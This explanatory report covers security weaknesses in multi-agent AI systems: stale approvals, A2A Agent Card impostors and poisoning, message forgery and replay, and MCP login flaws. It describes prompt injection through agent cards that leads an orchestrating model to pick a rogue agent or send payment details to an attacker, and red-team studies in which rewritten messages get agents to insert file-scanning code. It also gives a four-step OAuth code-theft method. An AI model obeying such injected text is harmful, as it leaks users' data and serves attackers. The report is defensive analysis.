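Approvals often leave a long gap between the check and the action, because a person or another agent has to read something before approving it. Suppose a reviewer approves a script named `release.sh`, which uploads a new build to a test server. The approval can refer to the file's name or to its hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's content. Editing the file changes its hash but not its name.

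| Time | What happens | Approval by name | Approval by hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | The reviewer reads the script and approves it | Covers `release.sh` | Covers the content with hash `3f9a…` |
| 10:02 | A subagent with a different task changes the upload address to the production server | Still covers `release.sh` | The file's hash is now `c071…` |
| 10:03 | The software that runs scripts compares the file with the approval | The names match, so the build goes to production | The hashes differ, so the software asks for a new approval |

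The hash prevents this only if the software runs the same file contents it checked. If the software checks the hash and then opens `release.sh` again by name to run it, another agent can swap the file in between, as in the printing example. The software should instead copy the script to a place where no other agent can write, check the hash of the copy, and run the copy if it matches.

The hash also doesn't cover anything outside the file. If `release.sh` reads the upload address from a settings file, a subagent can redirect the upload without changing the script. To prevent this, the approval must also include the settings file's hash or state the address directly.

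A hash also doesn't show whether permission is still in force. Zheng and colleagues tested a setup where one system grants permission for a write and another carries it out. When somebody withdrew permission between the two steps, the write still went through, which made 9.1% of all writes unsafe. They recommend tying the permission to the write, for example with a token that the database validates when it makes the change.

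Software can also act before it gets approval. Rashidi's (2026) survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, describes two such flaws in Claude Code, both since fixed. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user accepted the trust dialog (CVE-2025-59536). In versions before 2.0.65, a malicious repository could extract data, including the user's API keys, before the user confirmed trust (CVE-2026-21852). Only two of the survey's 39 papers deal mainly with TOCTOU.

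Rashidi likens the first flaw to a TOCTOU race. The two are only partly alike, because nobody had to swap anything after the check. The software acted before the user answered, so it needed to wait for the answer, and a hash would not have helped.

### Replying to an A2A task that has changed

Agents that work through A2A can run into the same fault in their messages. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses that remain in A2A even if every agent follows the specification. They report eleven, including "Concurrent Access TOCTOU", which they class as a risk of tampering and of gaining extra privileges. They explain three of the weaknesses in detail but not this one, for which they cite the specification's sections on sending messages and on the protocol's core data objects.

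The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets a message name the task it belongs to, and the receiving agent must reject the message if that task doesn't exist or has already finished. But neither the task nor the message has a version number, and the sender has no standard field for saying that the message applies only if the task is still in the state the sender last saw. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a developer reference, lists the same message fields. The two sections also set no rule for cases where two clients write to one task at about the same time.

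Suppose two agents at a company are arranging a trip through a travel agency's agent, and both have access to the booking task. The agency's agent asks whether to book a standard room for £90, and the first agent prepares to answer "yes". Meanwhile, the second agent asks for a suite, so the agency's agent changes its question to whether to book one for £400. The first agent's "yes" then arrives with the right task number and a valid login, and the agency's agent books the suite.

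A2A requires the agency's agent to send updates, in order, to every client following the task. The first agent may therefore soon learn that the question has changed, but it may already have sent its answer. Finished tasks are safer because nobody can restart or continue them.

Two companies could agree to include the time of the last status update in the message's free-form metadata and to refuse any reply based on an older update. The specification doesn't require a receiver to check this, so it works only if both sides build it in. More simply, the first agent could write "book the standard room for £90" instead of "yes", so that its answer no longer fits if the question has changed.

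## How an agent finds another agent and decides to trust it

The agents in the hotel example already knew the travel agency's agent and had a login for it. Before that, an agent has to learn that the other agent exists, what it can do and where to send it tasks. Under A2A, most of this information comes from the Agent Card, which the other agent's owner writes.

### From Agent Card to delegated task

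Suppose an orchestrator at a company needs an agent that books hotels. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* offers three ways to get an agent's card. The orchestrator can fetch it from a standard path on the provider's website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, or look it up in a registry, or a developer can enter it in advance. The A2A Project's *Agent discovery* points out that an orchestrator using the standard path only has to find the agent's domain. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a count by the directory APIs.io, lists 421 providers with a card at that path, offering 2,667 skills, though only 258 of the providers conform to version 1.0.0 of A2A.

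| Step | What the orchestrator can verify | What it has to take on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch the card | The card came from the domain it asked | The domain belongs to the company it seems to belong to |
| Read the skills and the address | Nothing, unless the card has a signature | All of it |
| Choose an agent | Nothing new | The descriptions it compares are honest |
| Log in | The server controls the domain in the card's address | The card gave the right address and the right kind of login |
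| Delegate | The result came from the server it logged in to | The agent has the skill, handles the data properly and returns a true result |

Each skill on a card has a name, a description, some tags and perhaps a few examples. A2A doesn't define what the words in these fields mean. According to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), matching a task to an agent therefore takes either a model call or a routing table that the developer writes. The orchestrator gets the agent's address from the first interface on the card's list that it supports. The rules for this choice don't require the address to be on the domain that served the card.

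Logging in mainly identifies the orchestrator to the agency. The orchestrator learns little about the agency, and even less after handing over the task, because A2A is designed to let agents keep their reasoning and tools private. Lotfi and colleagues note that a client therefore can't check what the other agent does with its data.

### An impostor with a familiar name

If the agency's domain is `harbour-travel.example`, an attacker could register `harbourtravel.example`, copy the agency's card and change only the address where tasks are sent. Ghumare calls this shadowing, a term he takes from the security company Palo Alto Networks.

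The impostor can get a valid certificate for the new domain, because the usual kind of certificate only proves control of a domain. All the checks in the table then succeed, and the company's booking goes to the impostor. If the orchestrator logs in with a reusable key that the real agency issued, the impostor also gets the key and can use it at the real agency.

An attacker who can change the card in a registry or a cache doesn't need a similar domain. HTTPS protects the card on its way from the server, but not while it is stored. Ghumare gives no details of a real incident or a test, so it is hard to judge how often agents would accept an impostor.

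### A description that wins every task

A rogue agent can also appear under its own name and claim to be the best choice. *Agent In the Middle*, by a SpiderLabs consultant at the security company LevelBlue, tests this with four dummy agents on one computer. Three of their cards described agents that repeated text, reported the weather and converted currencies. The fourth described an agent that could do everything really well, and included an instruction that the model should always pick it.

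The consultant asked the orchestrating model what one British pound was worth in US dollars. In its reasoning, the model called the currency agent the most appropriate one, but it then chose the rogue agent because of the versatility and priority promised on that agent's card. A working rogue agent would have received the question and could have answered with a false exchange rate. The dummy agents just returned fixed text, so the test covers only the choice of agent.

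LevelBlue put one question to one unnamed model, so the test gives no success rate. The card also combined a boast with a direct order, and the model's reasoning mentions both, so the test can't show whether the boast would have worked alone. A newer model might well ignore such a crude order. It would have more trouble with a plausible lie, such as a false claim of live rates from forty central banks, because nothing on the card contradicts it.

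LevelBlue considers an attacker who has already broken into one of the agents. That agent might handle only weather questions and receive no valuable data. But the attacker can rewrite the agent's card to draw in tasks, and the data in them, that would otherwise go to the other agents.

### Card text that the model reads as an instruction

The order to "always pick this agent" is a mild case of prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an outside source as an instruction. A card can also contain instructions that have nothing to do with choosing an agent. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a simulation of such an attack by Keysight, which sells a tool for testing systems against it.

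In the simulation, a user asks the orchestrator to book a hotel and gives a name, city, dates and payment card details. The orchestrator has already downloaded the agent card of every agent it knows. It copies these agent cards word for word into a prompt, together with the booking request and a list of tools, and asks the model which agent should do the job and in what steps. Because the hotel agent's description includes an instruction from the attacker, the model's first step is to send the whole booking, with the payment details, to the attacker's server. Its second step is to delegate the booking to the hotel agent as usual, so the user may not notice anything wrong.

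The hotel agent example understates how useful the attack is, because that agent receives the booking anyway and a dishonest owner could just keep the data. The attack is more useful when the poisoned card belongs to an agent with no part in the job, or when someone can alter an honest agent's card without controlling the agent. The first case is possible because the orchestrator shows the model every card for every request. Keysight gives no success rate and doesn't say how current models compare.

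In *One Agent to Rule Them All*, a talk on the same weakness, Cohen says a malicious card can lead to data theft, phishing, denial of service and the spread of the attack to other parts of the system. He adds that attackers can exploit LLMs' hallucinations and users' trust in the models to get users to install the malicious agent.

Keysight's orchestrator let a single model read cards written by strangers, send web requests and run Python code. A safer design would choose the agent in a separate model call that has no tools and can only return a name from the list. A poisoned card could still get its agent chosen, but it couldn't make the orchestrator send the booking somewhere else. A routing table would also prevent this redirection, because no model would need to read the cards' descriptions.

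### What a signature on a card covers

The owner of an agent can sign its card so that clients notice any change. The specification uses a standard format called JSON Web Signature (JWS), and the owner's software proceeds as follows:

1. Remove the field for signatures, along with optional fields that nobody has set.
2. Put the rest into a canonical form, with the fields in a fixed order, numbers in a standard notation and no unnecessary spaces. Two programs that store the same card differently then get exactly the same bytes.
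3. Write a short header that names the signing algorithm and the key. The header can also give a web address for downloading the public key.
4. Sign the header and the card together with the private key:

signature = Sign(private key, encode(header) + "." + encode(card)).

The client prepares the card it received in the same way, finds the public key and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed a skill or the address since the owner signed. AG2's *Card Signing*, a manual page for an agent-building framework, points out that the signature stays with the card. So it still works after the card has passed through a registry or a cache, where HTTPS no longer helps.

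The signature can't show that the card is true. An owner can sign the claim "books hotels in 90 countries" even if the agent can't book hotels at all. The owner of LevelBlue's rogue agent could have signed its card without changing a word. A valid signature does make it possible to trace a false claim to whoever holds the key.

An attacker can try to bypass the check by removing the signature. The specification recommends in one place that clients verify at least one signature before trusting a card, and in another that they verify signatures when present. A client that follows only the second recommendation will accept the unsigned card. AG2 leaves the check off by default, but once a developer turns it on, AG2 rejects every unsigned card. It also checks cards that come from a registry or a cache, and the extended card, a longer version that some agents show only to clients that have logged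 in.

Another weakness is that the required header fields don't include an expiry date, so an old card stays valid as long as its key does. If the agency moves to a new domain and lets the old one lapse, an attacker could buy the old domain and circulate the agency's genuine old card.

### Whose key to trust

To check a signature, the client needs the right public key. It can store the keys of known partners or download a key from the address in the header. The second method is circular if the client knows nothing else about the owner. The impostor at `harbourtravel.example` can create a new key pair, sign the copied card and put the address of the new public key in the header. The client then downloads that key and accepts the signature as valid.

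The signature covers the header, so nobody can change the key's address without invalidating the signature. The impostor avoids this problem by making a new signature. The specification's steps for checking a signature don't require the key's address to belong to the provider named on the card.

Lotfi and colleagues list a "JWS Key Trust Model Gap" among the eleven weaknesses they identify and class it as a spoofing risk. They don't work through an example, but they probably mean an attack like this, because in their remedy for false skill claims they say clients must not rely on a key address that the card supplies.

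In AG2, the developer writes the function that finds the key, using the key's name and address from the card. If the function ignores the address and looks up the name in the company's own list, an impostor's signature fails verification. If it downloads whatever is at the address, a valid signature shows only that the card and the key came from the same unknown source. A compromise is to download keys only from domains the company already trusts.

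### Attesting to skills

Even with the right key, the client has only the owner's claim that the agent can do the job. Lotfi and colleagues call this weakness "Unattested Skill Claims". In their example, an agent advertises a skill in a sensitive field, such as one that requires confidential records. A client selects the agent, logs in and sends the records. The agent copies them and returns an invented result, which other agents may then build on. A2A reports no error because the agent has followed every rule of the protocol.

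They propose that a third party examine the skill and sign an attestation, which the owner attaches to the card. The attestation would tie together the skill, the agent's identity and signing key, and a period of validity. Clients would have to get the third party's key from a source they had set up in advance, and check the attestation before delegating any task that their own policy treats as sensitive. The format could be an A2A extension, so it wouldn't need a new version of the protocol.

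Lotfi and colleagues built a small model of the problem in Alloy, a program that searches for counterexamples. With A2A's existing protections, Alloy found a case that broke the security rule they had set. With attestation added, the rule held. This is good evidence that the proposal is internally consistent, but the proposal depends on attesters judging skills correctly and doesn't say how they should do that. A test also shows only how an agent behaved during the test, and Lotfi and colleagues say that attestation doesn't cover what the agent does later.

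### What A2A requires

In production, A2A connections must use encryption. An agent that receives tasks must authenticate every request and check that the sender has permission. Clients must not use expired or revoked keys to check a card.

Other protections are weaker. Signing a card and keeping a store of trusted keys are optional. Verifying a card's signature and checking the server's certificate are recommended, though most HTTPS software checks the certificate by default. There is no rule on evidence for skills. The strict rules thus mostly protect the agent that receives a task from unknown clients, while the client that sends out its data depends largely on recommendations.

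These rules don't seem to have changed since version 1.0.0. Lotfi and colleagues found signing optional in that version, and Ghumare, who used the specification as it stood on 17 August 2026, mentions no new requirement to sign. The bigger change came with version 1.0 itself, which defined exactly how to produce and check signatures. Cards have had a field for them since version 0.3.

### Comparing the remedies

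| Remedy | What it proves | Whom the company must trust | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed list of permitted agents | Someone at the company approved the agent | Its own staff and the agents' owners | A break-in at an approved agent |
| Curated registry | The agent passed the registry's checks | The registry | Changes after the check |
| Certificate | The server controls its domain | Certificate authorities | A similar domain |
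| Signature with a known key | The key's holder published this exact card | The key's holder and the source of the key | False claims by the holder |
| Skill attestation | A third party vouches for a skill | The third party | What the agent does afterwards |

For a company with a handful of partners, a fixed list is probably the best start. It should record each partner's domain and key, since an impostor can copy a name. A list wouldn't stop LevelBlue's attacker, who starts from an agent already on it. To limit that risk, the list can also state which tasks each agent may receive, so a weather agent never gets a payment question, regardless of what is written on its card.

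A list becomes hard to maintain as the number of agents grows, and a registry can take over some of the work. *Agent discovery naming and resolution the missing pieces to A2A*, a post by the software company Solo.io, suggests that a registry approve new agents, obtain attestations of their skills, scan their cards for prompt injection and issue signatures. These are a vendor's proposals, with no data on how well they work. A scan can miss an unfamiliar malicious instruction or a plausible lie about a skill.

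A registry's approval can also go out of date, like the reviewer's approval of `release.sh`. If the registry stores only the card's address, the owner can add a malicious instruction after the approval, and clients will treat the new version as approved. The owner's signature doesn't help, because the owner can sign the new version too. The registry needs to sign the exact card it examined, and clients need to check that signature. The registry's signature still covers only the card, and the owner can change the agent behind it at any time.

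A2A has no standard registry, as Ghumare notes, so each company has to build or buy one. To make registries searchable in a common way, AGNTCY's *AI catalog over directory* (2026) describes a catalogue format that can list A2A agents, MCP servers and other tools, and a search interface on top of it called Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD). The sample entry for a weather agent lists its capabilities and typical questions, such as one about the wind speed in Chicago. If publishers write these questions themselves, a rogue publisher could list questions on every subject so that its agent comes up in every search, much as LevelBlue's rogue card did with its description.

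The *ARD Specification* has sections on linking an entry to its publisher and on verification, so it at least addresses impostors. But ARD lets a client search several registries at once, and their checks may differ. An agent rejected by one registry could still appear in the results through another, unless the client accepts only entries from registries its operator has approved.

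## Reading, forging and replaying messages between agents

Even if a company has chosen an honest agent, an outsider may be able to interfere with the messages the company sends it. Suppose an online shop's orchestrator sends a refunds agent the message "Task 482: refund £40 for order 1182 to the customer's card." The message travels over plain HTTP, and the refunds agent accepts any message that arrives on its port.

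An outsider who controls a network link or relay on the route can read the message, including any customer details or passwords that the orchestrator put in it. They can change the refund from £40 to £400, or save a copy of the message and send it again an hour later, so the customer gets a second £40. Anyone who can reach the port can invent a message, such as a refund for an order of their own, without being on the route. An outsider on the route can also hold the message back. Cryptography can't prevent that, but numbering the messages lets the receiver notice a gap.

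A conventional refund program would accept only an order number and an amount, but an LLM agent usually accepts free text, so an outsider who forges a message to it can add an instruction, such as to email them the day's customer list. According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), messages between agents typically carry no cryptographic authentication, and agents often identify one another by conversational context and role descriptions. The outsider may therefore need to do little more than imitate the orchestrator's usual phrasing to pass as the orchestrator.

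### How OWASP defines the risk

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. The seventh entry, ASI07, is "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication". Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by one of the list's two or more leads, describes it as a "lack of encryption, authentication, or semantic validation" that lets attackers tamper with messages, replay them or manipulate agents' goals. In his example, an attacker registers a fake agent with a copied descriptor, and the other agents start sending it privileged instructions. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists the entry's controls as typed contracts, schema validation, digital signatures and nonces against replay. (A nonce is a value that a sender uses only once.)

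The category is quite broad because it includes semantic validation, which means checking whether the content of a message makes sense. Microsoft's one-line summary mentions only weak authentication and integrity checks. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) use a narrower rule to label the 487 publicly disclosed incidents in *The Agent Incident Registry*, assigning ASI07 only if somebody injected, spoofed, replayed, intercepted or altered a message in transit between agents. If a web page fools a subagent into sending a false report, the report still arrives as written, so the case falls outside their rule but arguably inside Sotiropoulos's.

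It is unclear how often such attacks happen. OWASP's launch post states that spoofed messages have misdirected entire clusters, but it names no incident of this kind, only incidents of memory poisoning and rogue agents. Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry can't be used to estimate how common any kind of failure is, because it contains only failures that people chose to disclose.

### What TLS, mutual TLS and signatures protect

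TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS, sets up new secret keys for each connection. Both ends use them to encrypt the data and detect changes to it. The server proves its identity with a certificate, and under mutual TLS the client does too. A digital signature applies to an individual message rather than a whole connection, and works the same way as on an Agent Card.

| What the outsider tries | TLS | Mutual TLS | Signature without TLS |
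| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the message | Fails on that connection | Fails on that connection | Works |
| Change it | Fails on that connection | Fails on that connection | The receiver notices, even after a relay |
| Invent one | Works unless the receiver requires a login | Fails | The receiver notices |
| Send it again | Fails on that connection | Fails on that connection | Works unless the message has a time and a nonce |

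An attacker can't replay recorded TLS traffic on a new connection because each connection uses different keys, though TLS 1.3's optional early-data mode lacks this protection. With ordinary TLS, the refunds agent has to identify the orchestrator separately, often by a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) recommends mutual TLS between agents, partly because an attacker can steal and reuse a bearer token.

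Mutual TLS still protects only one connection. If the shop uses a message broker, the orchestrator connects to the broker, and the broker connects separately to the refunds agent. The broker decrypts the message and could change £40 to £400 without either end noticing. Lun, Kolte and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIRROR* that third-party API gateways also decrypt traffic in normal operation. A mailbox file on a shared disk has no connection for TLS to protect, so any program with write access can edit the messages in it.

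If the orchestrator signs the message, the broker can't alter it unnoticed because it doesn't have the orchestrator's private key. The broker can still read the message unless the orchestrator also encrypts the content for the refunds agent.

Signatures can also fail for harmless reasons. Budzyn and colleagues note that a relay may read a JSON message and write it out again in a slightly different form, which changes its hash. They propose CBOR, a binary format with a fixed way of writing each value. Signing a canonical form, as A2A does for Agent Cards, also avoids this problem. Neither method helps if the relay is an LLM agent that rewords the task for the next agent. The relay has to sign its own version, and the receiver can compare that version with the original only if the relay attaches the original.

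A2A has no standard field for signing individual messages. Two companies that want signatures on their tasks have to agree on a format and put the signatures in an extension or the message's metadata.

### A signed refund, checked step by step

The signed version of the refund message could contain these fields:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Sender | `shop-orchestrator` |
| Recipient | `refunds-live` |
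| Task | 482 |
| Time | 14:02:10 UTC |
| Nonce | a random number, `9b1e…` |
| Content hash | the SHA-256 hash of the text of the request, `a41c…` |

The orchestrator's software sends these fields and the text together with

signature = Sign(private key, encode(sender, recipient, task, time, nonce, content hash)).

The encoding has to mark where each field ends. Otherwise, someone could move a digit from one field to the next without changing the signed bytes. On arrival, the software around the refunds agent makes the following checks and rejects the message if any of them fails:

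1. Find the sender's public key in a list that the shop maintains. It must not accept a key supplied with the message.
2. Hash the text, compare the result with the content hash, and verify the signature.
3. Check that the recipient is this agent.
4. Check that the time is no more than 300 seconds ago.
5. Look up the nonce in a store of recent nonces and, if it isn't there, add it.
6. Check that task 482 is open and that this sender may request refunds.
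7. Pass the text to the model.

If the outsider changes £40 to £400, the hash no longer matches. They can compute a new hash but can't sign the altered message, so the signature check fails. An invented message fails for the same reason. A copy sent one minute later has a nonce that is already in the store, and a copy sent an hour later is too old.

The recipient check prevents a less obvious attack. Suppose the shop also runs `refunds-test`, which moves no real money, and the orchestrator tests it with a refund of £5,000. Without the check, an outsider could forward that genuine message to the live agent.

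The software verifies the signature before storing the nonce. Otherwise, an outsider could copy the nonce into a forged message and deliver it before the genuine one, which the software would then reject as a replay. The model reads the message only after all the checks, because text it has read may influence it even if the software later rejects the message.

Step 5 must be atomic. If two copies arrive together and the software checks both before storing the nonce, both pass and the customer gets two refunds. This is a check-then-act race. The usual fix is to insert the nonce into a database under a uniqueness constraint, so the second insertion fails.

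### How many nonces to keep

The software needs to remember a nonce only for as long as the message would pass the time check. At 50 messages a second and a limit of 300 seconds, that makes

50 × 300 = 15,000 nonces.

With 16 bytes for each nonce and 8 for its expiry time, the store holds about 360 kilobytes of data. If the software also tolerates clocks that run up to 30 seconds fast, it has to keep some nonces for 330 seconds, and the total stored rises to 16,500. In both cases the store is too small for memory use to justify skipping replay protection.

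Mistakes are easier to make in running the store. If it exists only in memory, a restart empties it, and an outsider can replay any message from the previous five minutes. The software can prevent this by keeping the store on disk or by refusing messages dated before the restart. If several copies of the refunds agent share the work, they also need to share the store. Otherwise, one copy could accept a message that another has already handled.

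Slow inference can also make replay protection reject genuine messages if the software checks them only when the model reads them. In Khan's experiments with shared text, the median inference took 131 seconds, so a message that waits in a mailbox while its recipient finishes three such steps is 393 seconds old when the model gets to it. The software should instead check messages as they arrive, before they wait. A request may still be out of date by the time the model reads it, for example because the customer has withdrawn the claim, but replay protection can't fix such stale reads.

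An outsider may also try to avoid the checks. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) lists protocol downgrades among the threats to messages between agents. If the refunds agent still accepts an older, unsigned format for compatibility, the outsider can send messages in that format.

### What agents do with rewritten messages

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that intercepts and rewrites the messages sent to one agent. The attacker knew the task but not how the system worked, and couldn't tamper with the agents themselves. The attacker's LLM read each message, judged how well its earlier instructions had worked, and wrote a new one to suit the victim's role.

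The attacker tried to make the system either refuse to help or produce a specific output. On multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam set, that output was an answer four letters later in the alphabet, so B became F. On two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, the output was code with an extra function that scanned the user's file names. He et al. tested the attack on AutoGen and CAMEL, another framework for agents that converse, using four arrangements of GPT-4o agents.

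The attack succeeded at least 40% of the time in every setting and more than 70% of the time in most. In a chain of three agents on AutoGen, the malicious function got into 95.2% of the HumanEval solutions. He and colleagues think the other agents tended to accept it because it didn't interfere with the task. In their figures, refusals were easier to cause only on the exam questions. On the programming tasks, inserting the malicious function succeeded more often in 15 of 16 comparisons, although they write that refusals were easier to cause throughout.

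Intercepting later messages helped the attacker more. When three agents could all talk to one another, intercepting messages to the second changed 43.9% of AutoGen's biology answers, compared with 95.3% for the third. In a tree of agents, the attack's success rate rose from 19.5% to 40.7% as the attacker's messages became more persuasive.

Lun and colleagues repeated the attack in October 2026, using Gemma 4 31B. No public code was available, so they rebuilt the attack from the published description. The table compares the original and repeated results for attempts to produce a specific output, averaged over the four arrangements.

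| Success rate (%) | AutoGen, He and colleagues | AutoGen, Lun and colleagues | CAMEL, He and colleagues | CAMEL, Lun and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 57 | 60 | 64 | 30 |
| HumanEval | 91 | 100 | 91 | 37 |
| MBPP | 89 | 100 | 90 | 28 |

Lun and colleagues replicated He and colleagues' AutoGen results but failed to replicate most of their CAMEL results. The reason is hard to determine because the two studies used different models, selections of exam questions and criteria for success. Lun and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it made the final output wrong, whereas He and colleagues looked for a specific output. Lun and colleagues regard their baseline rates as only indicative. He and colleagues had also concluded that chains were the most vulnerable arrangement of agents and that discussion among agents helped. Lun and colleagues found no such pattern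 and advise against relying on the arrangement for protection.

Both groups also attacked MetaGPT, a system of agents that imitates a software company. He and colleagues succeeded in 76–100% of cases, depending on the victim and the task. Lun and colleagues, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 90% of cases on HumanEval and 100% on MBPP. Neither group tested today's strongest models, which may be less likely to follow odd instructions. Both groups assumed that the attacker could already rewrite messages, so the rates measure how often an attack succeeds after an interception, not how likely an interception is.

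In ChatDev, a similar system, the attack worked in 45–69% of cases through the technology chief and the programmer, but never through the chief executive or the chief product officer. He et al. attribute this to ChatDev's fixed goal and output for each phase of the work. If they are right, this supports typed contracts, under which the refunds agent would accept only an order number and an amount up to a set limit. But the chief executive and the chief product officer also don't take part in the coding phase, which alone may explain why the attacker couldn't use them to add a function.

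### Servers that let anyone in

An outsider doesn't need to intercept anything if a service answers everybody. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues reported how MCP servers on the public internet handle logins. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP session and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't a real MCP server.

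| How clients log in | Servers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No login | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Some tools are meant for everyone, so a server without a login isn't necessarily a security hole. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of these servers, and most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one belonged to a company's customer database. The company had meant it for internal use, but anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2025-61510. Zhou and colleagues don't give the size of the selection, so we can't calculate how common such cases are.

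The survey covers links between agents and tools, and nobody seems to have made a comparable count for links between agents. The survey also misses servers behind firewalls, whose owners may well be less careful about logins because they assume no outsider can reach them, as the owner of the customer database apparently did. Even a service that listens only on the machine's internal address needs a login, because other programs on the machine can connect to it.

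Servers that required a login also had flaws. With OAuth, a user logs in on the service's own page, and the service sends a one-time code to the client program, which exchanges it for an access token. Many MCP servers let any program register as a client without approval, because their operators can't know in advance which agents will connect. Zhou and colleagues could fully test 119 servers of this kind, and found at least one flaw in each and 325 in total.

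The most common flaw, on 114 of the servers, was that anyone could register a client and have its codes sent to any web address. An attacker can use this as follows:

1. Register a client and give the attacker's own website as the address for codes.
2. Send a user the login link for that client.
3. Wait for the user to log in on the genuine page and approve the request.
4. Receive the code, exchange it for a token, and use the tools with the user's account.

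TLS doesn't help, because every connection goes where it is supposed to. PKCE, an OAuth protection, doesn't help either. It requires the program that starts a login to present a secret when redeeming the code, but here the attacker's program starts the login, so the attacker knows the secret. PKCE does help when an attacker intercepts the code from somebody else's login, but 81 of the servers didn't enforce it properly. A careful user might notice an unfamiliar address on the approval page, but 72 servers didn't show the address. Zhou and colleagues recommend that servers accept only permitted kinds of address and always show the address to the user.

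These shares apply only to the 119 OAuth servers left after Zhou and colleagues took the 1,118 with open registration and removed duplicates and those they couldn't test. They excluded the 1,310 OAuth servers without open registration from the start.

### Webhook addresses in A2A

A delegated task can take hours, so A2A lets a client supply a webhook, a web address to which the other agent sends updates. The other agent's server then makes requests to an address that the client chose.

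A malicious client can exploit this by giving an address inside the agent's own network, such as that of an administration service that outsiders can't reach. The firewall lets the request through because it comes from a trusted machine. This attack is called server-side request forgery. The attacker can't freely choose the content of the request and usually doesn't see the reply, but some internal services act on any request they get. A client could also start thousands of tasks with a stranger's address as the webhook, so that the agent floods the stranger with updates. Anyone who changes the webhook on another client's task receives that client's results.

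The A2A specification recommends that agents reject internal addresses, but it doesn't require them to verify that the client controls the webhook address it gives. An agent's operator can add this check by sending a random value to the webhook and requiring the client to return it before the agent sends any updates. The agent has to check for internal addresses first, because this test also sends a request to the address. The server should then connect to the same IP address it checked, since a second lookup of the domain name could return an internal address, an attack known as DNS rebinding.

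The client faces the opposite risk. Its webhook is open to the internet, so anyone who learns the address can post a false notice that a task has finished. The client therefore has to check the credentials that come with each update and confirm that it started the task. If it uses an update only as a signal to fetch the result from the agent over an authenticated connection, a forged notice causes just one unnecessary request.

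### A proposal with a ledger and mathematical proofs

Budzyn and colleagues at the telecoms company Orange combine several protections into one design for communication between agents. Mutual TLS secures connections, and signed envelopes protect messages as they pass through intermediaries. Agents get permissions for one task at a time. A blockchain open only to approved members records the agents' public keys and any withdrawn permissions.

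The connections and envelopes use established techniques, and an operator could adopt them without the rest. The case for the ledger is weaker. It might help companies that don't want any one of them to control the list of keys, but a single company can keep such a list in an ordinary database. Budzyn and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent whose permission has just been withdrawn may still open new connections until the ledger has registered the change. They write that the ledger is not the root of trust, but later make it the root of trust for the keys that set up connections.

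An optional part of the design uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agent show that a message meets set rules without revealing the message. These proofs are slow to generate, and someone has to translate the rules into arithmetic first. The refunds agent doesn't need a proof that the refund is below £100, because it has to read the amount anyway and can check it directly. Proofs are more useful for a relay that should enforce a rule without seeing the content. Budzyn and colleagues admit that a made-up or malicious result also yields a valid proof if it meets the rules.

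The design gives each agent a trust score based partly on its response speed, and automatically withdraws an agent's permissions if its score falls too low. An outsider might shut out an honest agent by slowing its network connection. Budzyn and colleagues don't discuss this, but Lun and colleagues recognise the same kind of weakness in their own system, which drops routes that respond too late.

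Budzyn and colleagues want to combine current encryption with newer methods to prepare for quantum computers. This makes sense for confidential messages, because an outsider can record them now and decrypt them years later. It is less urgent for signatures on messages like the refund. A quantum computer that can forge the signature ten years from now is no threat to a receiver that stops accepting the message after five minutes, as long as the shop has changed its keys before such a computer exists. The newer signatures are also much larger, at 2,420 to 4,627 bytes instead of 64. At 50 messages a second, the smallest would add about 120 kilobytes a second, which hardly matters in a data centre but could matter on a drone's radio link.

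The paper gives no measurements of delay, cost or attacks prevented for the combined system, so for now it is best read as a list of components.

### Where cryptography adds little

If the orchestrator and the refunds agent run in the same process, a message between them is a function call, and no outsider can get in between. Anyone who controls the process controls both agents and can use both their keys, so a signature would add work without adding protection. Budzyn and colleagues acknowledge that some of their measures may be redundant in such systems. Running the agents as separate processes under one user account changes little, because a program that can read one agent's files can usually read the other's keys too. Signatures become worthwhile when the agents run under separate accounts or on separate machines, or when a broker sits between them.

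Keys can also cause failures. An expired certificate can stop every agent that depends on it. When an operator replaces a key, receivers have to accept both the old and the new one for a while, or they will reject genuine messages. If a key is stolen, every receiver needs to find out quickly. Clocks also have to be roughly correct, because with the 300-second limit, receivers will reject every message from a sender whose clock is six minutes slow.

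Lun and colleagues add a concern specific to LLMs, that agents are prone to leaking what is in their context. The private key should therefore be kept out of the context. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* recommends storing credentials in dedicated key vaults, and the software around the model can use the key to sign messages. This prevents the model from revealing the key, but an attacker who controls the agent could still get the software to sign false messages.

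MIRROR, a system built by Lun and colleagues, doesn't use keys. The sender uses five routes, such as five different gateways. Three carry the full message and its hash, and two carry only the hash. The receiver accepts the message if at least three routes deliver the same hash. An attacker who controls two of the routes can't get an altered message accepted, and can't block the genuine one if the other three work.

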